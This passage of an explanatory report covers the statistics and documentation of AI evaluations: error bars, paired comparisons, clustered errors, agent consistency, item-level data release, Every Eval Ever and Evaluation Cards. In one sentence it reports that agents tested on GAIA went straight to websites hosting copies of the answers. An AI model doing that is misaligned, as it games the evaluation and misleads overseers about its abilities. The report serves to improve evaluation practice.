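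Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended reporting the number of items and printing the standard error under every score. But Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

The formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the margin of error, which can't be right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the items, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software can compute. For 20 out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%.

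The choice of formula matters much less on larger tests. For 83 right answers out of 100, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government institutions, gives an interval of 74% to 89%. This matches the Wilson formula, while the simple formula gives 76% to 90%. For 80% on 500 items, the limits from the two formulas differ by less than half a percentage point. None of these intervals accounts for memorized answers or wrong answer keys.

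### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose one model scores 80% on 500 items and another scores 83%. If an evaluator has only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, and the difference is 3.0 ± 4.8 points. An evaluator who has the answers can do better by counting the items on which the models differ:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
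|---|---|---|
| First model right | 375 | 25 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 60 |

The 435 items on which both succeed or both fail favor neither model. With b = 40 items that only the second model gets right and c = 25 that only the first gets right,

difference = (b − c)/n = 15/500 = 3.0 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(65 − 0.45)/500 = 1.61 points.

The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 3.15 points, or −0.15 to 6.15. The second model is probably better, but the result doesn't exclude a tie. Pairing the answers reduced the margin of error by about a third without adding questions.

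If the counts had been 5 and 20 instead of 25 and 40, the scores would still be 80% and 83%, but the difference would be 3.0 ± 1.9 points and a tie would be unlikely. Readers often check whether two models' separate intervals overlap, and AAIMES Network warns that an overlap may leave no reason to call one model better. Here the separate intervals overlap with either pair of counts, although the second model clearly leads when the counts are 5 and 20. Miller therefore asks evaluators to publish paired differences and their standard errors.

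In the opening example, the same calculation gives A an overall lead of 1.6 ± 1.9 points, even if A and B agreed on as many items as their scores allow. On the hard items, B leads by 20 points, with a margin of error of at most 13.6 points, whichever items the two models got right. A's overall lead could therefore be due to chance, but B's lead on the hard items is very unlikely to be.

An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many items a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% level,

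n = 7.85 × v/d²,

where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences. In the example with 25 and 40, v is 0.129, so detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,100 items. Miller gets 969 under slightly different assumptions and suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. That is out of reach for tests whose tasks take as long to write as FrontierCode's. Such tests can still reveal large differences, but a ranking that depends on a point or two is not worth much.

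### Groups of related items

These formulas all assume that the items are independent. Ten questions about one passage are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller measured the effect with *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation within each group. On DROP, which has several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one was 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in many languages, the clustered error was nearly twice as large as the simple one, but on the reading test RACE it was only 10% larger.

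Survey statisticians summarize the effect in one number. If each group has m items and results within a group correlate at ρ, then the variance of the score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) applies this to GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K templates with many variants each. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. With ten variants of each template, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Qiu then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value 51% of the time.

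On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project have much less in common (ρ was about 0.04). Limiting a test to 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups, because data from one or two projects contain almost no information about how projects differ. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the right value 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Qiu addressed this by estimating the differences between projects from other systems' published results. Ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the increase in spread for a typical new submission to within about 3%, as long as the test included at least two projects.

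### Running the same items again

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Repeated runs reduce this source of uncertainty but not the uncertainty from the choice of items. If V is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, W the average variance between runs on one item, and K the number of runs, then

variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n.

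In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The evaluator should average each item's runs first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating five runs of 500 items as 2,500 independent results is a mistake. If the model gives the same answers in every run, this mistake makes the margin of error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

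Some evaluators try to steady the score by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that low temperature. A model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at a lower temperature, always get the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's true/false example, this triples V, the part that further runs can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

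### Accuracy on these items and on similar ones

The right margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of accuracy that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the specific items in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider set of similar items that they represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper as NIST AI 800-3.

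Suppose a model answers 500 items identically on every run and gets 400 right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no margin of error, because rerunning those items would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is 80% ± 3.5 points, because another 500 items might have been easier or harder. According to NIST's overview, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that will use exactly the tested prompts can act on such a difference, but it may not hold on new ones.

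Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*. Its simplest form resembles the one-parameter formula that Desai and colleagues used, but treats the item difficulties as random draws from the wider set. The spread of these difficulties shows how much the score might change with a new sample of items.

The study tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed-effects model gave much the same accuracies as simpler methods, with narrower intervals. It also showed that GPQA's chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the language models.

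Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how their results vary. In BIG-Bench Hard, models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument results, the penguin results varied more from question to question but less when a model answered the same question again. An evaluator could therefore learn a lot by reading the penguin questions that models keep failing. Repeated runs would do more to steady the argument score than the penguin score.

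The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simplest version assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally well, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found false for safety benchmarks. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check such assumptions. But the statistics can't establish what the wider set is. Generalized accuracy on GPQA applies to questions like GPQA's, so it doesn't answer Raji and colleagues' question of whether a benchmark's items represent anything as broad as reasoning.

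### How consistently agents behave

For an agent, variation between runs can matter as much as the average. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks five times and both succeed in 80% of attempts. The first completes the same 80 tasks every time and never completes the other 20. The second completes every task in four of its five attempts. A company using the first agent could assign those 20 tasks to a person, but the second agent might fail at any task, so the company wouldn't know which ones to reassign.

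Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent in the example scores 1 on every task and the second scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An earlier version of the study gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes. Because the formula was public, readers were able to spot the error, and the Princeton team corrected it.

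They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were the 165 in GAIA, a test of general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another. They tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

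After every task, they also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Agents have become better *calibrated*, meaning that tasks finished with 80% confidence succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Most models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but some still failed when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

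Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, but how small the gains look depends on the scale. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score had less room to rise because it averages several measures, some of which, such as tolerance of technical faults, were already close to 1 for most agents. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. The finding that agents still vary from run to run is firmer than the finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

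Consistency is also not useful without accuracy. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80, because it fails so often. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. It also set the temperature to zero where possible, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. With 26 tasks, the margin of error on an 80% success rate can be as large as 15 percentage points.

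Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmark testing, asks evaluators to report how much each task's outcome varies between runs. Reporting this takes little extra work once they have done the runs, and it would let a reader tell the two agents in the example apart.

### Which breakdowns a definition calls for

*Disaggregated results* are scores reported separately for parts of a benchmark, such as subtasks, languages or groups. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) was an early attempt to make them routine for language models. It used 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, domain and language, and seven categories of measurement. It reported results for 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and category, and readers could see which pairs were missing.

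Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue that researchers across AI should break down their results. They cite a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on lighter-skinned faces would have raised its measured accuracy without any change to the system. They also object to unexplained averages. For example, a simple average over the more than 200 tasks in BIG-bench gives sports knowledge the same weight as causal reasoning.

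Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by features that evaluators expect to affect performance or have shown to do so. A good definition already names many of them. For the two running examples, the breakdowns might be:

| Feature | Reasoning in word problems | Text that demeans social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | Extracting the quantities, choosing the operations, placing the numbers | Each of the five patterns of language |
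| Difficulty | Two or three steps, four or five, six to eight | Ordinary requests, and requests that invite insults |
| Language | None, because the definition covers only English | Each language the chatbot will use |
| Demographic group | Pupils' dialects, if the homework tool has to handle several | Women, people over 40, people with disabilities |

The table includes only breakdowns that follow from the definition or the intended use. It omits results by story length, which might be interesting, because nothing in the definition would lead a reader to expect them. It includes results by dialect because a school choosing a homework tool needs to know whether the tool works for all its pupils, even if dialect has nothing to do with reasoning.

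Reporting results by difficulty needs particular care because difficulty can be defined in several ways. The question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA poorly predicted which questions models got wrong. An evaluator could instead call an item hard if most models fail it, but those models should not include the ones being compared. If "hard" means "model A failed it", A will always score zero on the hard items. Defining difficulty by the number of steps in a word problem avoids this because the number doesn't depend on anyone's answers.

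A breakdown also works better if the evaluator planned the items around it. Burnell and colleagues want benchmarks to vary the important features systematically and to label each item with them. A random sample of word problems may contain only a few with seven or eight steps, and later analysis can't make up for the missing items.

### Small groups, many comparisons and selective reporting

Breaking up a benchmark leaves fewer items in each part. If 500 items are split equally among 20 subtasks, each has 25, and a score of 80% on one subtask has a margin of error of about 16 points. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. A score on so few problems is very weak evidence, so it is better to report the counts ("one of two") than a percentage.

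The number of comparisons is a second problem. If two equally good models take 20 independent subtasks and an evaluator tests each difference at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each difference here must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which makes every interval about 50% wider. This protects against false alarms but makes real weaknesses easier to miss. If a medical model seems to do worse for one group of patients, missing a real problem may do more harm than a false alarm. When such a result is uncertain, it is sensible to collect more items for that group before deciding.

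Developers can also choose which results to show, and with 20 subtasks, even a mediocre model will probably lead on one. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends disaggregated results as a guard against selective reporting, along with preregistration, which means publishing the study plan, including what will be reported, before running the study. The two work best together because disaggregating also gives a developer more results to choose from. An evaluator should name the main breakdowns beforehand, report all of them, and label anything discovered later as exploratory. Preregistration protects less when a developer tests its own models, since outsiders can't easily check whether the developer had seen the results before writing the plan.

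### The case for releasing every result

Some readers will need breakdowns that the evaluators didn't report. They can calculate these only from *item-level data*, a record of each model's answer and score on every item. They also need this data to compare two models item by item or to account for related items. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found that such data was rarely released, and they praised HELM as an exception. They also cited an estimate that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, but it came from a 2018 study and so describes the field as it was then.

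Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that releasing item-level data should be the default wherever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, they built OpenEval, an archive that puts results from many benchmarks into one format. It holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, from 444 models. Each record stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, along with the model's settings, response and score. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some datasets have too few models for the statistical methods used to look for several abilities.

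Jiang and colleagues used the archive to find bad items. Across models, they correlated the score on each item with the score on the rest of the test. A good item has a clearly positive correlation because stronger models get it right more often. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84, but others had correlations near zero or negative, which may mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor reviewed by experts, still had some weak items, but a smaller share.

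Jiang and colleagues took about 1,000 items from a part of bAbI meant to test simple deduction and grouped them by which models answered them correctly. In a typical item, the model reads that sheep and wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three groups that matched the correct answers almost perfectly: "sheep", "wolf", and either "mouse" or "cat". If scores depended only on deduction, the animal should not matter. Some models apparently tended to answer with certain animals, perhaps because people commonly fear wolves, and scored well when that answer happened to be correct.

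Few evaluators would have planned a breakdown by animal, which shows why exploratory analysis is useful even though preregistered results deserve more trust, and why outsiders need the data to do it. A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro suggested that models differ more by kind of reasoning than by school subject, so the obvious breakdown into subjects such as physics and psychology may not be the most informative. GPT-5 drafted the names for those kinds of reasoning from the items, and Jiang and colleagues treat the interpretation as descriptive.

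Qiu's work on SWE-bench also reused existing data, in this case public task-by-task results from 129 systems. A team planning a new test could therefore estimate the test's precision without running a model.

### Leakage, privacy and cost

The most serious objection to release is that models will learn the answers. Jiang and colleagues reply that a standard public record helps developers filter test items out of training data and helps outsiders investigate suspected contamination. They also accept hidden test sets, access limited to verified researchers, and delayed release.

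The filtering argument assumes that developers want to filter. A developer that doesn't could train on the released items or use them to generate similar ones. AAIMES Network therefore thinks that only withholding a large part of a test set will reduce contamination substantially. Agents can also find answers during the test. When Princeton University's tracker team audited its GAIA runs, it found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team has since blocked the common copies. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation program avoids open release by testing volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment.

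An evaluator can provide much of the benefit without publishing the questions, by releasing a table with a code for each item, the group it belongs to, and each model's score on each run. Readers can use the table for paired comparisons, clustered standard errors, measures of consistency and any breakdown for which it has labels, and it doesn't expose questions or answers that a model could memorize. Such a table would not have been enough to discover the problem with bAbI, because that required seeing the answers. For hidden tests, a trusted outside body could inspect them.

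Privacy and safety are reasons to withhold some data. Hospital notes can identify patients, and a test of knowledge about weapons may contain instructions for making them. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy sometimes rules out release, but observe that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite greater privacy problems. AAIMES Network suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. The public version would describe how the evaluator built and checked the dataset, possibly with invented examples. Even a table of scores could identify a patient if it includes demographic labels, because a small hospital may have only one patient of a given age and diagnosis.

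The extra work is the weakest objection to releasing results from a single evaluation. The model has already produced its answers, so researchers only have to convert, check and upload them, and shared formats and conversion software make this easier. Maintaining a common archive is harder. Jiang and colleagues concede that someone has to recruit contributors, fill gaps in coverage and pay for storage for years. Researchers also have reasons to hold data back, since others might find flaws in their systems or publish the next result first. Burnell and colleagues propose giving each set of results a citable identifier and having funding agencies make release a condition of their grants.

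## Standard records for documenting evaluations

LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has two published scores on MMLU, 63.7% and 48.8%. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores came from different *evaluation harnesses*, programs that give a model the questions and mark its answers. HELM's harness produced the higher score. A reader who saw only the two numbers could not have known that they weren't comparable.

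To interpret a score, a stranger needs six kinds of information:

| Information | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|
| Construct | Treating accuracy on science questions as a measure of general reasoning |
| Items | Comparing a score on part of a benchmark with a score on all of it |
| Prompt and settings | Crediting the model with a gain that came from its tools |
| Scoring | Comparing two numbers that share a name but come from different formulas |
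| Who ran the evaluation | Taking a developer's own result for an independent one |
| Known limits | Using a test for a purpose its creators advise against |

A record that omits settings can mislead readers about which model did better, because changing a setting can reverse the comparison. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than the older Opus 4.1 with the Claude Code scaffold (77.8% vs. 42.2%) but lower with the CORE-Agent scaffold (42.2% vs. 51.1%).

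Scoring can be just as ambiguous. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss and N is the length of the text, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. With the same L, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

### Following one result through its record

Every Eval Ever is a standard format for results and a public collection of records in that format. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a community of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation. By May 2026 the collection held over 200,000 results.

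Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, print one of these records. The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The format has five blocks:

| Block | Contents for this result |
|---|---|
| Source | Writer ran the test with its own harness, version 0.3.0, and is independent of the model's developer |
| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking, running on software called SGLang |
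| Settings | Temperature, maximum length of reply and similar details, if the contributor supplies them |
| Result | Accuracy of 0.8434 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better; the dataset's location; the date of the run |
| Item-level data | A linked file with every question, answer and score, if the contributor supplies one |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 0.8434 means 167 right answers, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The record also shows that Writer used a copy of the dataset from another Hugging Face account. If the score looks odd, a reader can check whether the copy differs from the original.

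The format requires the model, the dataset, the metric and the score, but not the settings. Batzner and colleagues made the settings optional because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. On average across the 31 kinds of source in the collection, only 23% of entries give the temperature and 30% give the number of items.

When results conflict, as they do for LLaMA 65B, the collection keeps both records, each naming the harness used. Nobody edits a record once the maintainers have accepted it. A correction is a new record that points to the old one.

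The format still has gaps. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments from contributors. In one, a contributor complains that nothing marks a score as an average over several benchmarks, so software can't reliably identify averages. It is also unclear what to enter as the evaluator's relationship to the developer when a website passes on scores that someone else produced.

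### What benchmark cards and preregistration add

Writer's record describes its metric as accuracy on GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions but doesn't state what those questions are meant to measure. A *benchmark card* includes that information. It describes the benchmark independently of any model, with fields for its goal, intended users, data sources, annotation, scoring, limitations and unsuitable uses.

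GPQA's card describes all 448 questions, but Writer's score covers only 198 of them. A reader who used the card's count to calculate the score's margin of error would get one that is too small.

The card's overview and goal fields can hold a definition of the construct. But it has no field for evidence that scores agree with other tests of the construct or predict anything outside the benchmark, although Bean and colleagues, in their checklist, ask authors to justify validity. The "validation" field is for quality control and steps that make the evaluation repeatable.

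*Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a similar form, a questionnaire about an evaluation's context, scope, structure, method and alignment. Its completed examples cover three very different tests: ImageNet; HumanEval, a programming test that runs the model's code; and MT-Bench, which uses a language model as judge.

Readers cannot tell from a card or a run record whether the evaluator left out results. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An evaluator who runs the test five times and reports only the best run will, on average, overstate the model's typical score by about 1.7 points, even if every field in the record is accurate. If the evaluator preregisters the prompt, the number of runs and the main comparison, readers can check the report against that plan.

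Reuel and colleagues found no preregistration link for any benchmark in their audit. They may have missed some preregistrations, because the link is a field of their own that neither of their two main sources supplies. They plan to connect their cards to PREP-Eval, a proposed preregistration protocol for AI evaluations, once it is running.

### How Evaluation Cards combine these records

Evaluation Cards is a website that combines Every Eval Ever's run records with benchmark cards and basic facts about each model. To decide what a report should contain, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, published between 2020 and 2025, and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed 12 people (the abstract says 10) who run evaluations or use them in policy work. They recruited the interviewees through their own networks, and seven of them work in North America.

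The recommendations cover design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. The website includes only those that usually leave evidence in published material, so it has no fields for pilot runs or for changes the evaluator made partway through.

Each score on the site has a path through five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate them with a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH:

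| Level | Meaning | This score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that reports several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score is for MATH-500, not the whole MATH dataset, as a reader would otherwise probably assume. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500* page gives the 99.4% score for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model think for longer. The path does not include the model's settings, so a reader has to look for the reasoning effort elsewhere in the record.

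The site then computes four *signals*, which indicate how far a reader can check or compare a result:

- *Reproducibility*: the site flags a result if the temperature or the maximum length of reply is missing. For agents it also requires the harness, the plan and the limits on the run.
- *Completeness*: this is the average share of 28 fields that are filled in for a benchmark.
- *Provenance*: the site states whether the developer or someone else reported the score, whether others have reported it too, and which risks the benchmark relates to.
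- *Comparability*: the site flags a group of scores for the same model, benchmark and metric if (highest − lowest) / (range of the scale) is above 0.05.

For GPT-5 on MATH-500, three organizations' scores range from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). The difference is (98.9 − 84.7)/100 = 0.142, so the site flags it. The 98.9% may differ from the 99.4% above because the site averages each organization's scores over different setups before comparing them. Vals AI, another independent tester, reports 96.0% on its *MATH 500* page.

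A gap of 14 points on 500 problems is too large to be chance. It could come from a difference in reasoning effort, or the site could have listed scores from two versions of MATH under one name. The flag gives readers a reason to investigate, but it can't show which explanation is right.

### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied these signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 reported results, as of June 2026.

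| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack a basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups with the same metric from several organizations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% of 181 |

These figures describe the collected records, which may contain less detail than the original publications. One record gives GPT-4o's scores from HELM's public leaderboard and lists the harness version as "unknown". But HELM has released detailed files from its runs, and Every Eval Ever has a converter that can read the temperature and length limit from such files. A setting can therefore count as missing because of how the score was added to the collection.

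The same caution applies to comparing developers with outsiders. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both groups had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers document their results less well. Part of the gap may be because a harness log lists settings automatically and a launch announcement usually doesn't.

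The median of 10.7% is better evidence of how many benchmark cards remain to be written than of how carefully people document benchmarks. It equals three filled fields out of 28. Among the benchmarks on GPT-5's page, those with a card were 93% complete and those without one were 11% complete. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark was one without. A benchmark with a detailed 50-page paper would still score about 11% until someone made its card.

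The last figure in the table comes from a small sample that was not chosen to be representative. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance. On a 30-item test, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which is enough for a flag. Reuel and colleagues found such a gap in only 7.2% of all pairs with results from more than one party, apparently because most of those pairs had no shared metric.

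The site has since grown. The EvalEval Coalition's page *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* covers 134,652 combinations. It reports that at least one setup item is undisclosed for 78% of them and that scores from different parties diverge in 21% of cases.

The test has changed, so the fall from 96.5% to 78% does not show that reporting has improved. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the site now checks up to eight items, including the harness version and the number of attempts. Some items accept any of several fields, so an evaluator who omits the temperature can now pass the decoding check by giving a related setting. The site checks for a reasoning budget only if the record contains some sign that the model used extended reasoning, so a sparse record can get fewer checks than a detailed one.

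The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* still says that only about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation, which matches the old test. Anyone who quotes these figures should say which test they come from.

### Who fills in the fields

Filling in 28 fields for each benchmark and a run record for each result is a lot of work, and much of it repeats what authors have already put in a paper or model card. Reuel and colleagues observe that this kind of documentation has rarely been widely adopted. Both projects therefore automate as much as they can. Every Eval Ever converts logs from three common harnesses, so an evaluator who uses one of them doesn't have to type in the settings. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes another converter, which turns a record into the short file that puts a score on a model's Hugging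 Face page. So far it supports only four benchmarks.

Documenting a result can save others from having to produce it again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the collection would cost about $220,000 with a mid-priced model and $370,000 with an expensive one. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and leave out the extra cost of agents, so the real cost would be higher.

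A language model writes the benchmark cards from each benchmark's publications, its Hugging Face page and a catalog of datasets. A second program flags statements that these sources may not support. Each field can also list its source and the evidence for it, which makes errors easier to find. But Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field passes the second program's check if its content is true, even when the most important point is missing.

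For example, a card for BBQ could accurately repeat the creators' description of the benchmark as a test of social bias, but omit the later finding that its accuracy score mostly tracks reasoning. Other researchers published that finding, so a program that draws mainly on the creators' material may miss it.

Software also has to recognize that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model. Reuel and colleagues checked their name-matching rules on 200 names of each type, and the rules were right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They had refined the rules on the same collection, so accuracy on new names may be lower. Merging two benchmarks by mistake creates false disagreements between organizations, while splitting one benchmark in two makes it look as if fewer organizations have tested it.

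The benchmark categories are even less certain, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, assigned them from the benchmarks' names alone. The name "BBQ", for example, doesn't suggest social bias, so the model has to recognize the benchmark from memory. The audit relies on these labels for its finding that developers are more often the only source for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

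### What a complete record leaves open

A record of every basic setting may not be enough to repeat a result. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers item by item with HELM's published answers. In one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same thing, both runs used the same recipe, random seed and 1,000 item numbers, but they had no items in common. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same instructions selected different products. The researchers noticed only because the record format identifies each item by its content as well as its number.

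In another benchmark, the model Pythia's answers were blank and scored zero in HELM's official run, but not in the rerun. HELM had instructed the software to stop at the first line break, and the replies in the official run began with one, so the software cut everything after it. Both runs used the same temperature and length limit, but different software had served the model. The researchers found the blank answers in the records but had to search HELM's own files and code to find the cause. Item-level data, which OpenEval also collects, made both discoveries possible. In its guidance for researchers, the EvalEval Coalition likewise warns that a result can be reproducible in principle without having been reproduced.

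Completeness is even weaker evidence of validity. Reuel and colleagues say that their score measures documentation, not the rigor of the evaluation. StereoSet could have an excellent card, because its creators published their definition, methods and scoring formula, but an accurate entry in every field would not make the item about Afghanistan a test of stereotyping. A good card would help a critic find such faults sooner by putting the definition next to a description of the items.

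A well-documented benchmark can also have poorly documented results. MMLU-Pro has 26 of the 28 fields filled in, but 98% of the 5,079 results reported on it were missing a basic setting.

### Showing gaps or grading them

Evaluation Cards shows which information is missing, but it sets no pass mark, gives no letter grades and never estimates a missing value. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers might still advertise a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. The site makes this easier by showing completeness as a percentage, which many readers will treat as a grade.

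The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* guide says the project treats an undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made". That is unfair to an evaluator who stated the temperature in an appendix that the software didn't read. Marking the blank "not found in the collected sources" would be more accurate and would give the evaluator a reason to supply the missing detail.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, does use grades. A developer's report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for each it doesn't. The standard's creators drafted it from an earlier checklist and their own judgment of what readers need, then revised it after expert review. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports that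 leading developers published before it existed, partly to learn which recommendations are hard to follow.

Grades make sense for STREAM because it covers a narrow field in which outsiders often can't rerun the test and have to rely on the developer's report. A total score can still mislead if a report earns most of its points on easy criteria but omits a detail the reader needs, so the separate grades are more useful than the total.

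A minimum standard would not have worked for a collection of old results. If Every Eval Ever had required the temperature and length limit from the start, nearly all of the combinations in the audit would have been incomplete or absent. But an evaluator's harness has both settings when it runs a test, so the collection could require them for new runs and still accept older results with gaps.

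## Who has adopted these practices and why others resist them

Public bodies now ask evaluators to follow many of these practices, mostly through voluntary guidance. The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's purpose as supporting valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who run automated benchmarks on language models and agents, whether they work for a developer, a company that uses the models or an outside tester.

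### What NIST's draft asks of evaluators

The draft has three stages. Researchers at Princeton University went through them practice by practice in their response:

| Stage | What NIST asks evaluators to do |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Define what the evaluation is for, and select benchmarks that serve that purpose |
| Running the test | Design a procedure that allows fair comparisons, resembles real use and keeps costs down; document the settings; track results; look for bugs |
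| Analysis and reporting | Estimate the uncertainty from the model's varying answers and from the choice of items; consider publishing item-level results as well as averages; qualify the claims |

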